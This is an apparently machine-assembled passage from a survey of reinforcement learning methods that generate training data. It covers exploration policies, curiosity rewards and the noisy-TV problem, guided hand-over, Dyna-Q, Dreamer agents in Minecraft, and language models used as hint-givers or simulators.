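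Data from another model can still be useful. Training a teacher by reinforcement learning produces a huge number of practice answers, which developers usually throw away. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) reports that training students to copy these answers works less well than standard distillation. Many of the answers come from early stages of the teacher's training and may be far from anything the student would write. When the copying was followed by preference training, which raises the probability of better answers relative to worse ones, the results matched standard distillation on average, with no new text from the teacher. One likely reason is that the comparisons train the student to avoid worse answers, which good examples alone do not.

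### Separate policies for exploring and for doing the task

In the methods so far, the generator is usually better at the task than the learner, but a generator can also specialise in exploration. Many agents receive a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar states. If a single policy is trained on both this and the task reward, it may keep seeking novelty instead of doing the task. Using one policy to explore and another to do the task avoids that conflict, but it makes the learner's data off-policy, which risks the tandem effect.

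Schäfer and colleagues used one policy to explore and collect all the data, and a second policy to learn the task from that data using only the task's reward. In some of their harder grid and corridor tasks, the second policy needed up to 40% fewer episodes to reach high scores than the best single-policy methods. However, results varied a lot between runs, and the version based on DQN did badly throughout the corridor tasks.

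When the explorer trained on curiosity alone, the two policies drifted further apart. In an easy grid task, the learner still solved it using data from an explorer that never scored well itself. In a harder corridor task, the learner performed worse. A penalty on the difference between the policies' action probabilities kept the two policies close and made the results steadier.

In *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021) let the learner influence which data is collected. Their agent multiplies the probabilities that the task policy and the exploring policy give each action, then rescales the products to get the probability of choosing it. If the task policy gives three actions 50%, 45% and 5%, and the exploring policy gives them 10%, 80% and 10%, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about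 12%, 87% and 1%. It mostly takes the unfamiliar action that also looks reasonable for the task, so the data stays close to what the learner might do.

On four control tasks with frequent rewards, the two-policy agent did as well as or slightly better than soft actor-critic, a standard method that explores by keeping its actions fairly random. On versions with sparse rewards, the two-policy agent learned several times faster. Adding the curiosity reward to a single policy helped in two of the sparse tasks and hurt in the other two. Systematic exploration can also be slower. In a corridor with a tiny goal right beside the start, random movement found the goal first.

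Another way to keep the two policies close is to build both from one network. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning with Analogous Disentangled Exploration* (Liu, Liang and Van den Broeck, 2020) describes a network that takes the state and some random numbers as input. It outputs its estimate of the best action when the random numbers are set to zero, and exploratory actions otherwise. On a pole-balancing task, this kept the two policies much closer than separate networks did. Across 14 control tasks, the design did about as well as or better than one standard method on 11, and on 13 when added to an older method.

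The explorer can also be a population of policies. Khadka and Tumer (2018), in *Evolution-Guided Policy Gradient in Reinforcement Learning*, randomly change the policies and keep those with the highest total reward. All of the population's experience goes into the replay buffer of an ordinary actor-critic learner. The learner adds its own experience to the buffer, and a copy of it periodically replaces the weakest policy in the population.

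One of their tests was balancing a double pendulum. With a reward at every step, the learner alone and the combined system both solved the task in under 3,000 episodes, while evolution alone took about 22,000. The researchers then held back all the reward until the end of the episode, which could last 1,000 steps. The learner alone failed, evolution again took about 22,000 episodes, and the combined system took about 10,000.

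### Guides that start an episode and hand over

A guide that already does the task moderately well can help more directly. Copying its policy into the learner and continuing training from there often fails in actor-critic methods, because the critic starts out untrained and updates based on its inaccurate estimates make the actor lose the skill it began with. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) instead leaves the guide unchanged and uses it to choose the actions at the start of each episode.

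The guide acts for the first h steps and the learner for the rest. At the start of training, h is nearly the whole episode, so the learner only has to handle the last few steps. As the pair does well enough, h shrinks until the learner acts alone. The learner therefore generates a growing share of the data, which is the remedy that worked in the tandem experiments.

In the earlier task that needs 20 correct choices in a row, random play succeeds about once in a million attempts. A guide that makes each choice correctly 90% of the time completes the task in only 12% of attempts, but it gets the learner to the last choice in about 14%. The learner soon finds the correct last choice, then has to find only the one before it, and so on back to the first. If it remembers what it has found, it learns all 20 choices in about 130 attempts on average. It then succeeds every time, far more often than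 its guide.

Uchendu and colleagues prove a more general version. With simple exploration, the amount of experience needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task, but with a suitable guide it grows only polynomially. The guide must reach the states that an ideal policy would visit at least 1/C as often as that policy does, but it need not act well in them. In the example, C is about 7. The error bound is proportional to C divided by the square root of the amount of experience, so doubling C requires about four times as much experience for the same guarantee.

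In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up any object from a tabletop, using camera images. The guide learned by imitating demonstrations. The table shows average success rates after training.

| Demonstrations | Imitation alone | Q-learning with demonstrations in its replay record | Q-learning with a guide that hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19% | 0% | 91% |
| 200 | 23% | 92% | 92% |
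| 2,000 | 40% | 92% | 93% |
| 20,000 | 92% | 93% | 95% |

The guide helped a great deal with 20 demonstrations but hardly at all with 200 or more. When the robot had to pick up one particular object, the guided learner still had an advantage with 2,000 demonstrations. It succeeded 52% of the time, against 15% for Q-learning with the same demonstrations and 42% for a method that combines imitation with reinforcement learning.

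Handing over did not help on every task. On a task where a robot hand opens a door, with the full set of 100,000 recorded steps, the guided learner scored 28.5 and the same method without a guide scored 50.2. On the grasping tasks, choosing the moment of the handover at random in each episode, instead of following the gradual schedule, slowed early learning but led to similar final results, so most of the benefit there probably comes from starting in useful states.

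A bad guide can make learning slower than random exploration. Uchendu and colleagues give the example of a guide that stands still in a maze. The learner then takes over at the entrance with less time left in each episode, and has little chance of reaching the exit until the guide controls a smaller part of the episode.

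## Networks that choose which experiments to run

For many tasks, no guide is available that already knows roughly what to do. The generator can then choose actions whose outcomes the learner cannot yet predict, making each action an experiment. The learner is usually a world model, and the environment determines every outcome it trains on. It is difficult to decide which experiments to reward the generator for.

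### A reward for wrong predictions

Schmidhuber's 1990 design pays the controller for the model's mistakes. One cycle has five steps:

1. The controller chooses an action.
2. The model predicts what the controller will observe next.
3. The environment responds.
4. The controller receives a curiosity reward that rises with the model's prediction error.
5. The model trains on what actually happened, which tends to reduce its error in similar situations.

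The model's training lowers the error and the controller's training raises it, so Herrmann and colleagues describe the pair as playing a zero-sum game.

Suppose an agent has a button that always plays a high note. Its model predicts the probability of a high note, starting at 0.5, and the model's error is the distance between that probability and the outcome (1 for high, 0 for low). The controller's reward for each press is this error. If each press halves the error, the rewards are 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and never total more than 1, so the controller soon does better by trying something else. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) calls this effect boredom.

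In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, using only a curiosity reward, which is higher when outcomes are harder to predict. They hid the score and the end of each game from the agents. With the better of two prediction methods, the curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern that is harder to predict. Running out of lives brings back the familiar opening screen, so the agent learned to stay alive.

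The researchers suggest that curiosity worked well because game designers arrange their games so that new sights come with higher scores. When they did not, a curious agent could do worse than one acting at random. In a maze with nine rooms and a reward only at the far end, an agent without curiosity never found the goal, but with an added curiosity reward it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

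### The noisy television

Suppose a second button plays a high or a low note at random. The model's error then averages 0.5 whatever probability it gives, and training can't reduce it. The controller gets a total reward of about 50 from a hundred presses of this button, but can never get more than 1 from the first button. It therefore keeps pressing the random button, and the model learns nothing.

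Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that stays in front of a screen full of static. Burda and colleagues tested it by putting a television in their maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after enough training.

The problem can occur without true randomness, because a predictable process is effectively random for a model that is too small to learn it or has no data on its cause. What the agent predicts also matters. In the Atari games, agents that predicted every pixel did badly, probably because small, irrelevant details made up most of the error.

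One remedy is to predict only the features of a scene that the agent's actions affect, so that the agent ignores a television that plays by itself. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that this fails when the agent can control the television, as it could in the maze.

### Rewarding progress instead of error

Schmidhuber's 1991 fix rewards the controller when the model's expected error falls. A separate confidence network learns to estimate this error in each situation, and the reward is the drop in its estimate. For the button with the fixed note, the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0, so the controller receives a total reward of 0.5. For the random button, the estimate stays near 0.5 and the reward averages about zero. The reward also favours easy lessons over hard ones, because the error falls faster on the easy ones.

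In a test world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others fixed, the model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to 10 times faster than with random search. The curious agent soon concentrated on the states where the model could still improve.

Measuring progress is harder than this result suggests. One method that needs little computation compares the model's error on an outcome before and after a single training step on that outcome. Suppose the random button plays a high note and training moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.55. The error on that note falls from 0.5 to 0.45, which looks like progress, but the next note is just as unpredictable as before.

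*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared this one-step method with several others on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half had a fixed picture, while each cell in the other half showed a new random picture at every visit. The agent started on the edge of the random half and moved for 35,000 steps while a model learned to predict the pictures. The table gives the model's final error on the fixed pictures, averaged over five runs. A model that predicted mid-grey for every black-or-white pixel would have an error of about 7.

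| How the agent explores | Final error on the fixed pictures |
|---|---|
| Reward for prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, using the picture | 6.84 |
| Reward for rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Reward for one-step progress | 2.94 |
| Random movement | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, using the position | 2.22 |
| Reward for error above a learned baseline | 1.86 |
| Reward for error above the true baseline | 1.74 |

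The prediction-error agent soon spent all its time among the random pictures. One-step progress did much better, but still worse than moving at random. Random movement is unusually effective here because the grid has no obstacles and half of it is worth learning.

Bhaskara and Wang's own method subtracts from the model's current error the error that will remain once the model has learned all it can. A second network learns to estimate this remaining error. That only requires learning how hard each cell is to predict, which is easier than learning the picture, and the network's estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true value after 400 steps. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random movement. The test is small and leaves out methods that need several world models.

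In random network distillation, one network learns to copy the output of another whose random weights never change, and the agent earns a reward where the copy is poor. This favours unfamiliar inputs without predicting what happens next, so the choice of input is crucial. The method worked fairly well with the agent's position as input, but with images as input, every random picture is unfamiliar and earns a reward. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes how an agent with a repaired reward could ignore a television flipping between a few preset images, yet stay stuck forever in front of one that keeps showing new images.

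A network that generates fake data can also help detect unfamiliar states. *Generative Adversarial Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) trains one network to generate game states and another to distinguish them from states the agent has visited. The agent earns a bonus for reaching states that the second network classifies as generated. The generated states affect only where the agent goes and are never added to its record of what happened.

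The two networks must be carefully balanced. If the first network's invented states are too crude, the second recognises every real state with certainty and gives no useful bonus, but if they are perfect, it cannot distinguish familiar states from rare ones. When the researchers trained either network ten times as often as the other, the method failed even on a simple chain of states.

### Rewarding information

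Another repair measures how much an experiment changes the model's beliefs. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, used a model that counts outcomes. If an action has led to state k in 3 of 10 attempts, the model gives that outcome a probability of 0.3. One of the three rewards they proposed is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new probabilities q and the old probabilities p:

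D(q‖p) = Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ/pₖ)

The sum is over the possible outcomes k. The result is in bits if the logarithm is base 2, and it is zero when the probabilities do not change.

When a random button has played five high notes and five low ones, the next note changes the model's estimate of the chance of a high note from 5/10 to either 6/11 or 5/11, which earns a reward of about 0.006 bits. After 500 notes of each kind, another note earns less than a millionth of a bit. The button therefore earns almost no reward once the model knows the odds, even though each note is still unpredictable.

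A random part of an environment can be the best place to explore for a while. In the larger of two test environments, 99 of the 100 states responded predictably, so one attempt at each action was enough. In the remaining state, every action led to any of the 100 states with equal probability, and the model needed many attempts to estimate the odds. An agent with a closely related reward, based on the change in entropy (a measure of uncertainty), learned to go straight to that state. It brought the model's entropy to 459, close to the true value of 460.5, in 26 million steps, while random exploration took 1.6 billion. In the smaller environment, random exploration was ahead for about the first 8,000 steps because the curious agent first had to find where there was something to learn.

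Information gain also distinguishes being wrong from being unsure. The next table compares three experiments, each with a yes-or-no result. Surprise, a common measure of prediction error, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result.

| Probability of "yes" before | Result | Probability of "yes" after training | Surprise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
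| 99% | No | 10% | 6.6 bits | 5.5 bits |
| 50% | No | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 99% | Yes | 99% | 0.01 bits | 0 bits |

In the first row, the gain is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.99) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.01), or about 5.5 bits, because the model's confident prediction was wrong and has changed. In the second row, the prediction was uncertain and remains so. A reward for surprise would give 1 bit for every such experiment, no matter how many were run, while a reward for information would give nothing. The information reward for the first experiment would also be small if the "no" were a fluke after hundreds of "yes" results, since training on the whole record would then barely change the prediction.

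Even a well-measured curiosity reward can interfere with the task. Storck and colleagues mention one environment in which curiosity helped an agent reach its goal sooner and another in which it delayed the agent. Herrmann and colleagues expect the interference to fade in fully learnable environments, because the agent gets no more curiosity reward for what it already knows but still gets reward for the task.

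### Experiments written as networks

The early curiosity systems tried to predict every detail of the next observation. Many useful questions are broader, such as whether a marble will end up in the left half of a tray. The answer depends on a sequence of events but leaves out nearly all of their details. In 1997, Schmidhuber built a system for such abstract questions, in which two learners bet on the yes-or-no results of computations and the winner took a point from the loser.

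Herrmann and colleagues (2022) extended this idea by having the controller generate each experiment as the weights of a small network. In their full design, the small network controls the agent until one of its outputs signals that the experiment is over. Another output gives the result, and a value above 0.5 counts as "yes". The model has to predict the result from the weights before the experiment runs. The weights can encode any computation that fits in the network, so the controller can in principle generate a very wide range of experiments.

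The first test used a simplified version in a two-dimensional simulation, where an invisible force field pushed the agent. Each experiment consisted of a one-layer network that turned the agent's position and velocity into a push, and a number that set how long the experiment ran, up to about 100 steps. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and getting very close to a hidden goal added 100. The simulation had no randomness, so the researchers could safely reward the controller for the model's prediction error.

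Training began with 100 random experiments and continued for 1,000 rounds. In each round, the controller wrote an experiment for the current state, the simulator ran it, and the result went into a record. The model trained on the record, and the controller trained to write experiments whose results the model would predict incorrectly. The controller's training included no information about where the goal was.

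Over 30 runs, each with its own force field and goal, the curious controller reached the goal more often per step than random experiments did. Without the curiosity reward, the agent usually failed to reach it at all. The controller's experiments lasted 22.9 steps on average, and the random ones lasted 50. Random experiments of about 20 steps did no better than the longer ones, so the difference in length does not explain the result.

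The experiments became longer over time despite a penalty for each step. The model also became better at predicting the results of the new experiments, relative to random ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the controller gradually ran out of short experiments with unpredictable results and had to use longer ones.

In a separate test, the experiments did not interact with any environment. Each was a recurrent network with three hidden units and no input, which ran until its own output halted it. The researchers call these thought experiments, by analogy with the work of mathematicians. The answers still come from outside the controller and the model, because running the small network determines the result, regardless of the model's prediction.

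Here the reward was the information gain, averaged over all the recorded experiments. It declined steadily after a short initial phase, and the experiments again grew slightly longer, although length was not penalized this time. The decline is only weak evidence that fewer informative experiments were left to run because, as the researchers note, each new experiment makes up a smaller share of a growing record and so would change the model less in any case.

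Both tests are very small, and no experiment combined them into the full system. In the force-field test, the controller took 100 training steps per round, and each step ran a candidate experiment from a stored state. The comparison of goals per step counts only the recorded experiments, not these practice runs. The practice runs also relied on a simulator that could return to any stored state and calculate exactly how a small change in the experiment would affect its result, neither of which is possible with a real robot.

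It is also unclear how useful the questions were. The controller generates both the actions and the rule that turns them into a "yes" or a "no", so even a correct and surprising answer can be useless. The researchers compared their method only with random experiments and with no curiosity. They also expect that generating weights directly may not work well for large networks.

### Planning where to explore

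Most curiosity methods reward an agent for its model's error only after it reaches a new place, so the controller learns to return to a place that is no longer new. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, an agent that uses a world model to look for new situations before reaching them.

The agent starts with recordings of a few random episodes and then repeats three steps. First, it trains the world model and five small networks on all its recordings. Each small network predicts the next camera image in compressed form. Second, it trains an exploring policy on imagined experience, rewarding it for reaching situations where the five predictions disagree. Third, it runs that policy in the real environment and adds the new recordings to the rest.

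The reward is the variance of the predictions:

D(s, a) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (μₖ − μ̄)²

where K is the number of networks, μₖ is the prediction of network k for action a in state s, and μ̄ is the average prediction. If five networks predict a lamp's brightness in an unvisited room as 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the variance is 10. The networks disagree because they started with different weights and saw the data in different orders. A visit to the room provides the real brightness, and training then brings the predictions together.

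This reward also deals with the noisy television. If the screen's brightness jumps at random between 0 and 12, each network eventually predicts the average, 6. All five are almost always wrong, but they agree, so the reward falls to about zero.

Disagreement is an approximation of information gain. Let h be the next image in compressed form and w the weights of a correct model. The expected information gain is

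I(h; w | s, a) = H(h | s, a) − H(h | w, s, a)

where H is entropy. The first term is the total uncertainty about the next image, and the second is the randomness that would remain even with the correct model. Plan2Explore assumes the same amount of randomness everywhere, so only the first term affects its choices. It therefore measures what the agent could still learn about average outcomes. The 1995 agent would stay at a random state to learn the odds, but Plan2Explore has no reason to stay once its networks agree on the average.

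Sekar and colleagues tested the agent on 20 simulated control tasks, such as standing, walking and flipping. The agent saw only small camera images and explored for up to a million steps without any task reward. The researchers then gave it the reward for a task, and it trained a new policy for that task inside the world model. Without further practice in the environment, the agent did better than earlier curiosity methods and almost as well as Dreamer, a similar agent that had received the task reward throughout.

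During exploration, the world model's predictions only guide where the agent goes. If the model wrongly predicts something new behind a door, the agent goes there, records what it actually finds, and the model improves. If the model fails to predict something new, the error is harder to correct, because when all five networks make the same wrong prediction, the agent has no reason to check it. The task policy depends more heavily on the model because it trains on the model's predictions.

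*Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes DySCOVER, a robot system in which a world model's curiosity signal helps guide the robot towards experiences that improve a separate vision network.

### Suggestions from language models

A curious agent has to learn that keys open doors. A language model was trained on text about keys and doors, so it can propose experiments likely to be worth trying. It can also be wrong about the agent's particular world.

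Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, used a language model to suggest actions to a reinforcement learner in three simple grid worlds. Every five steps, the model received a text map, the agent's recent actions and the task, and suggested an action. The agent received this suggestion as an extra input and could learn to follow or ignore it. The researchers checked a sample of 30 suggestions by hand and found that 73% were the best possible action. The table shows final success rates, including those of an agent given perfect hints by a planning program.

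| Task | No hints | Language-model hints | Perfect hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go to a particular door | 74.2% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| Pick up an object described by its location | 17.2% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

With hints, the agent reached 50% success on the easiest task after 120,000 steps instead of 1.08 million. Jain and Grossmann conclude that hints help more as tasks get harder. The middle task fits this poorly, because the language model's hints added less than a percentage point there, while perfect hints added 22. The gain on the hardest task shrank to less than two points when the hints came every ten steps, and to about three when the agent also received the task description as text.

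Jain and Grossmann made the hints optional because earlier systems often let a language model control the actions or define the reward, which leaves the learner little chance to overrule wrong advice. In the task that needs 20 correct choices in a row, if each hint is independently right 73% of the time, an agent that always follows the hints would succeed about once in 540 attempts, compared with once in a million for random choices. But if the hints are right about 19 choices and always wrong about the other, the agent never succeeds, while random choices eventually would. A consistent error is therefore much more harmful to exploration than occasional mistakes, even if the advice is more accurate overall.

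*LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that language models guide robots more reliably when their advice is less detailed. In its method, the language model proposes goals, such as how to approach an object, and the robot earns an exploration reward based on those goals while it learns the movements itself. The method learned efficiently in simulated tasks with sparse rewards, though a wrong goal could still lead it to reward the wrong behaviour.

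When the language model is itself the agent, making its actions more random may add little useful variety. An agent that operates a phone might tap the same button in slightly different places or miss it. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) therefore has the model write a short strategy before it acts. The model samples its strategies with more randomness than usual and its actions with less, so that it tries different ideas in separate attempts. After a success, the model is prompted to write a new strategy inspired by it, so that it keeps trying several solutions.

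An experiment that trained no weights shows most clearly how much it matters to test a language model's ideas. In *Retrieval Augmented Learning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5-turbo play short battles and raids in the video game StarCraft II. The model proposed a strategy, tried it in similar situations and wrote an assessment each time. After enough trials, it summarised the strategy's actual benefits and drawbacks in a database for later games. For comparison, the researchers had the same model reflect on its last step and use its conclusions straight away. Each win rate below comes from 20 games.

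| Task (the game's label) | No reflection | Untested reflection | Tested strategies, after 25 practice games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_3z | 35% | 0% | 95% |
| 2a_harass | 35% | 40% | 70% |
| 3ph_harass | 5% | 0% | 20% |
| 4s_vs_1R4r | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 4s_vs_5r | 30% | 55% | 50% |

On the first task, the model did worse with untested advice than with none, but it won nearly every game once it had tried out its ideas. The other differences are smaller, and a gap of five points is a single game. The game determined what happened after each move, but the language model judged whether the strategy had worked, so a misreading of the battle could still enter the database as experience.

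## Training on imagined experience

An agent that chooses its own experiments still has to wait for the environment to respond. A world model removes the wait by predicting the response, usually the next state and the reward. The learner can then train on imagined experience, in which the world model generates the responses.

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models* that "world model" can also mean a general-purpose simulator that supports reasoning about causes and alternatives. For Q-learning, a model only needs to predict the next state and the reward, which complete the record of a step when added to the current state and action.

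### Dyna-Q

Sutton's Dyna applied one learning procedure to both real and imagined steps. Dyna-Q is the version that uses Q-learning. It repeats four operations:

1. The agent takes an action, usually the one with the highest estimated value, and observes the reward and the next state.
2. It updates the value of that action with the Q-learning formula.
3. It updates the model, which stores the reward and next state that followed this action in this state.
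4. It does the following n times: pick a state it has visited and an action it has taken there, look up the model's prediction, and apply the Q-learning formula as if the step had just happened.

With n = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning.

A standard test uses a maze with 47 cells, in which the shortest route to the goal takes 14 steps. The only reward is 1, for reaching the goal. All value estimates start at zero, the discount factor is 0.95, and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards its target.

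| Imagined updates per real step | Episodes to reach near-optimal performance |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 25 |
| 5 | about 5 |
| 50 | about 3 |

The first episode takes about 1,700 steps no matter how many imagined updates the agent makes. Imagined updates, like replay, don't help until the agent has found its first reward.

Reaching the goal raises the value of the last step from 0 to 0.1. Without imagined updates, the value of the step before it changes only when the agent takes that step again, and then only to 0.0095 (0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1). With 50 imagined updates per real step, the values spread back through the maze while the agent is still wandering near the start of its second episode. By the end of the third episode, it has learned the best route from every cell it needs.

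Training on imagined steps reduces the number of real steps needed but takes more computation, and picking the remembered steps at random wastes much of that computation. At the start of the second episode, almost every imagined step leads from one cell with a value of zero to another, so learning from it changes nothing. A variant called prioritized sweeping works backwards from values that have just changed, and often finds the best route through a maze 5 to 10 times faster.

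The model used for this maze is only a lookup table, so the whole improvement from 25 episodes to 3 comes from using old experience more often.

Engineers still use the same method with models that can predict new situations. *Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning Modeling and Control of Non-linear Dynamics* (Abdelsalam, Gamal and El-Badawy, 2025) applies it to a laboratory beam with a rotor at each end, which moves somewhat like a helicopter. The researchers' model was a set of equations fitted to 1,000 data points from a 10-second recording. Every few episodes, they added simulated rollouts to the real ones in the learner's replay buffer. They report that this controlled the beam more accurately than reinforcement learning on real experience alone.

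### Three uses of a world model

Dyna-Q uses its model to produce training data, but a model can also help an agent plan when it chooses an action. MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays board games and Atari games, searches through possible sequences of moves before choosing one. It is not given the rules of the game. Instead, as Zidan and colleagues explain, it learns a model that predicts only the quantities that matter for planning, so it does not need to predict what the screen will look like.

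A third option is to give the imagined futures to the policy as an extra input. Imagination-augmented agents, a design from 2017, run several rollouts in a world model, summarise each one, and pass the summaries to the policy with the current observation. The policy trains on real rewards, so it can learn to ignore unreliable predictions, much as the grid-world agents could with a language model's hints.

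Only the first use is fully two-network data generation. When a model only helps to choose an action, a wrong prediction may lead to a bad move, but the learner still trains on the true result from the environment. MuZero is a mixed case. Its search generates some of its training data, because the policy learns to favor the moves that the search rated highly, but the rewards it learns to predict come from the real game.

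Feeding a model's predictions to the policy is probably the safest way to use the model, but it gives up much of the model's appeal. Holland, Talvitie and Bowling (2018), in *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces*, object that this essentially makes the model part of the policy. The model then no longer replaces real experience, which is hard to collect.

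### How Dreamer learns

Dreamer is the best-known family of agents that learn almost entirely from imagined experience. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third generation, DreamerV3. Its world model has several parts:

- An encoder compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a short code.
- A sequence model keeps a running memory of earlier codes and actions.
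- A dynamics predictor uses that memory to predict the next code before the next image arrives.
- Two further networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues.
- A decoder reconstructs the image from the code and the memory, which forces them to retain what was in it.

Dreamer records what happens as the agent acts in the real environment and trains the world model on these recordings. One loss trains the dynamics predictor to match the code that the encoder produced for the actual next image. A second loss, with a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. If this second loss had too much influence, the encoder could learn to give every image the same code, which would be perfectly predictable but would carry no information about the image. To prevent this, Dreamer ignores both losses once they are small enough.

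The imagined part starts from a recorded moment. The actor chooses an action, the model predicts the next code and the reward, and this continues for 16 steps. The model doesn't have to draw any images along the way, which saves computation. The critic then learns to predict the total reward from each imagined state. Its target is

R = r + γc[(1 − λ)v′ + λR′]

where r is the predicted reward, and c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. The critic's own estimate for the next state is v′, and R′ is the same target calculated from the next state onwards. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. Suppose the reward is 0, the critic values the next state at 4, and the rest of the rollout gives 8. With λ = 0.5 and no discounting, the target is 6. At the end of the rollout, the critic's estimate stands in for everything that would follow.

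The actor learns to favour actions that led to a higher total than the critic expected. A small bonus for randomness keeps it exploring.

Dreamer relies heavily on its critic because its 16-step rollouts are short compared with the time over which it plans. Its discount factor is 0.997, and 0.997¹⁶ is about 0.95, so if an agent earned the same reward at every step, about 95% of a state's value would come from rewards after the rollout ends. The learner therefore depends on two sets of generated answers, the model's predictions for the next few steps and the critic's estimate of the rest.

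Real experience limits the errors because the world model trains on it, every rollout starts from it, and the critic also trains on recorded rewards, although with less weight than on imagined ones. The reward predictor and the critic originally started with random weights and could predict large rewards that did not exist, which delayed learning. Hafner and colleagues fixed this by making both networks predict zero at the start.

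### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game set in a randomly generated world of blocks. To get a diamond, a player has to collect materials and make a series of tools that build on earlier ones. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes.

DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. It was rewarded for obtaining each item in a sequence of 12 that ended with the diamond. According to the preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every DreamerV3 agent trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, while none of the other methods tested found any. Training took nine days on one graphics processor, compared with nine days on 720 for an earlier agent that first learned from human play.

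One hundred million steps is about 58 days of game time, so even with imagined experience the agent learned far more slowly than a person does. The researchers also made it easier to break blocks, which normally requires holding a button down for a long time. The result counts agents that found at least one diamond during training, which is much easier than finding one in most games.

Dreamer 4 had a harder task, because it had to learn from recordings without playing the game at all. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, including their mouse and keyboard actions. Training had three phases:

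1. The world model learned to predict how the video continues after an action.
2. The same network learned to predict the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks, which produced a policy that imitates the players.
3. Reinforcement learning improved this policy on imagined rollouts that started from recorded moments, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitating policy.

Half of the training clips showed players completing a task, and the policy learned to imitate these. The world model learned its predictions only from clips drawn evenly from all the recordings. Otherwise it would have been trained on too many successes and would probably have predicted success too often.

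The finished policy then played 1,000 one-hour episodes in the real game, following a fixed sequence of subtasks the researchers had set. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. That is only 7 episodes, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.3% and 1.4%. Still, no earlier agent had found diamonds after learning only from recordings.

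For comparison, the researchers trained Gemma 3, a model already trained on large amounts of text and images, to imitate the same players. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. The imitating policy from Dreamer's second phase already did better than Gemma, so imagined practice explains only part of the difference. Practice in the third phase then raised the success rates further, especially for the harder items, and the agent also reached them sooner.

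The passive Atari agents in the tandem experiments failed largely because they could never test their mistaken estimates. Imagined rollouts let a passive learner try its own actions, although the results come from the world model instead of the game. If the model predicts a reward where there is none, the policy can learn to pursue that reward.

To check the accuracy of the Dreamer 4 model, the researchers had a person attempt 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The player completed 14, compared with 5 in the best of the earlier Minecraft models tested, which tended to add large structures that nobody had built. But Dreamer 4's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed.

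*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes video that changes smoothly from video that stays consistent with one underlying world. If the iron in an inventory slowly turned into stone, the video would be smooth but inconsistent. Consistency matters more for an agent that needs the iron later.

### Language models as simulators

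A world model can also output its predictions as text. DreamGym, the system in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), uses a language model to simulate the environment for another language model that is learning to act. This is meant to avoid the high cost of practice in real environments.

In DreamGym, the agent proposes an action, such as a click on a web page. The simulator generates written reasoning about what should happen, based on the action, the task and the history so far, and then produces the next state. It uses stored experience to help keep its predictions realistic. DreamGym also generates new tasks that are difficult but solvable for the current agent. The agents improved consistently across several environments, both when they trained only in simulation and when they moved on to the real environment.

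In DreamGym, the generated data includes both the tasks and the environment's responses to the agent's actions. A language model trained on text about many online shops can predict roughly what follows a click on "add to basket", but not that a particular shop has just sold out. This kind of practice probably works better for teaching general skills, such as filling in forms and recovering from mistakes, than for teaching facts about a particular site.

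*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* argues that the main obstacle for such agents is the quality and structure of their experience, and that a useful simulator can do more than imitate the environment. For instance, it can provide tasks of the right difficulty. The argument is reasonable for the choice of tasks but weaker for the simulator's predictions, which still have to be right wherever the agent will rely on them. By 2026, this approach was established enough for Zidan and colleagues to treat language-only world models as a separate category.

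### Replaying real experience instead

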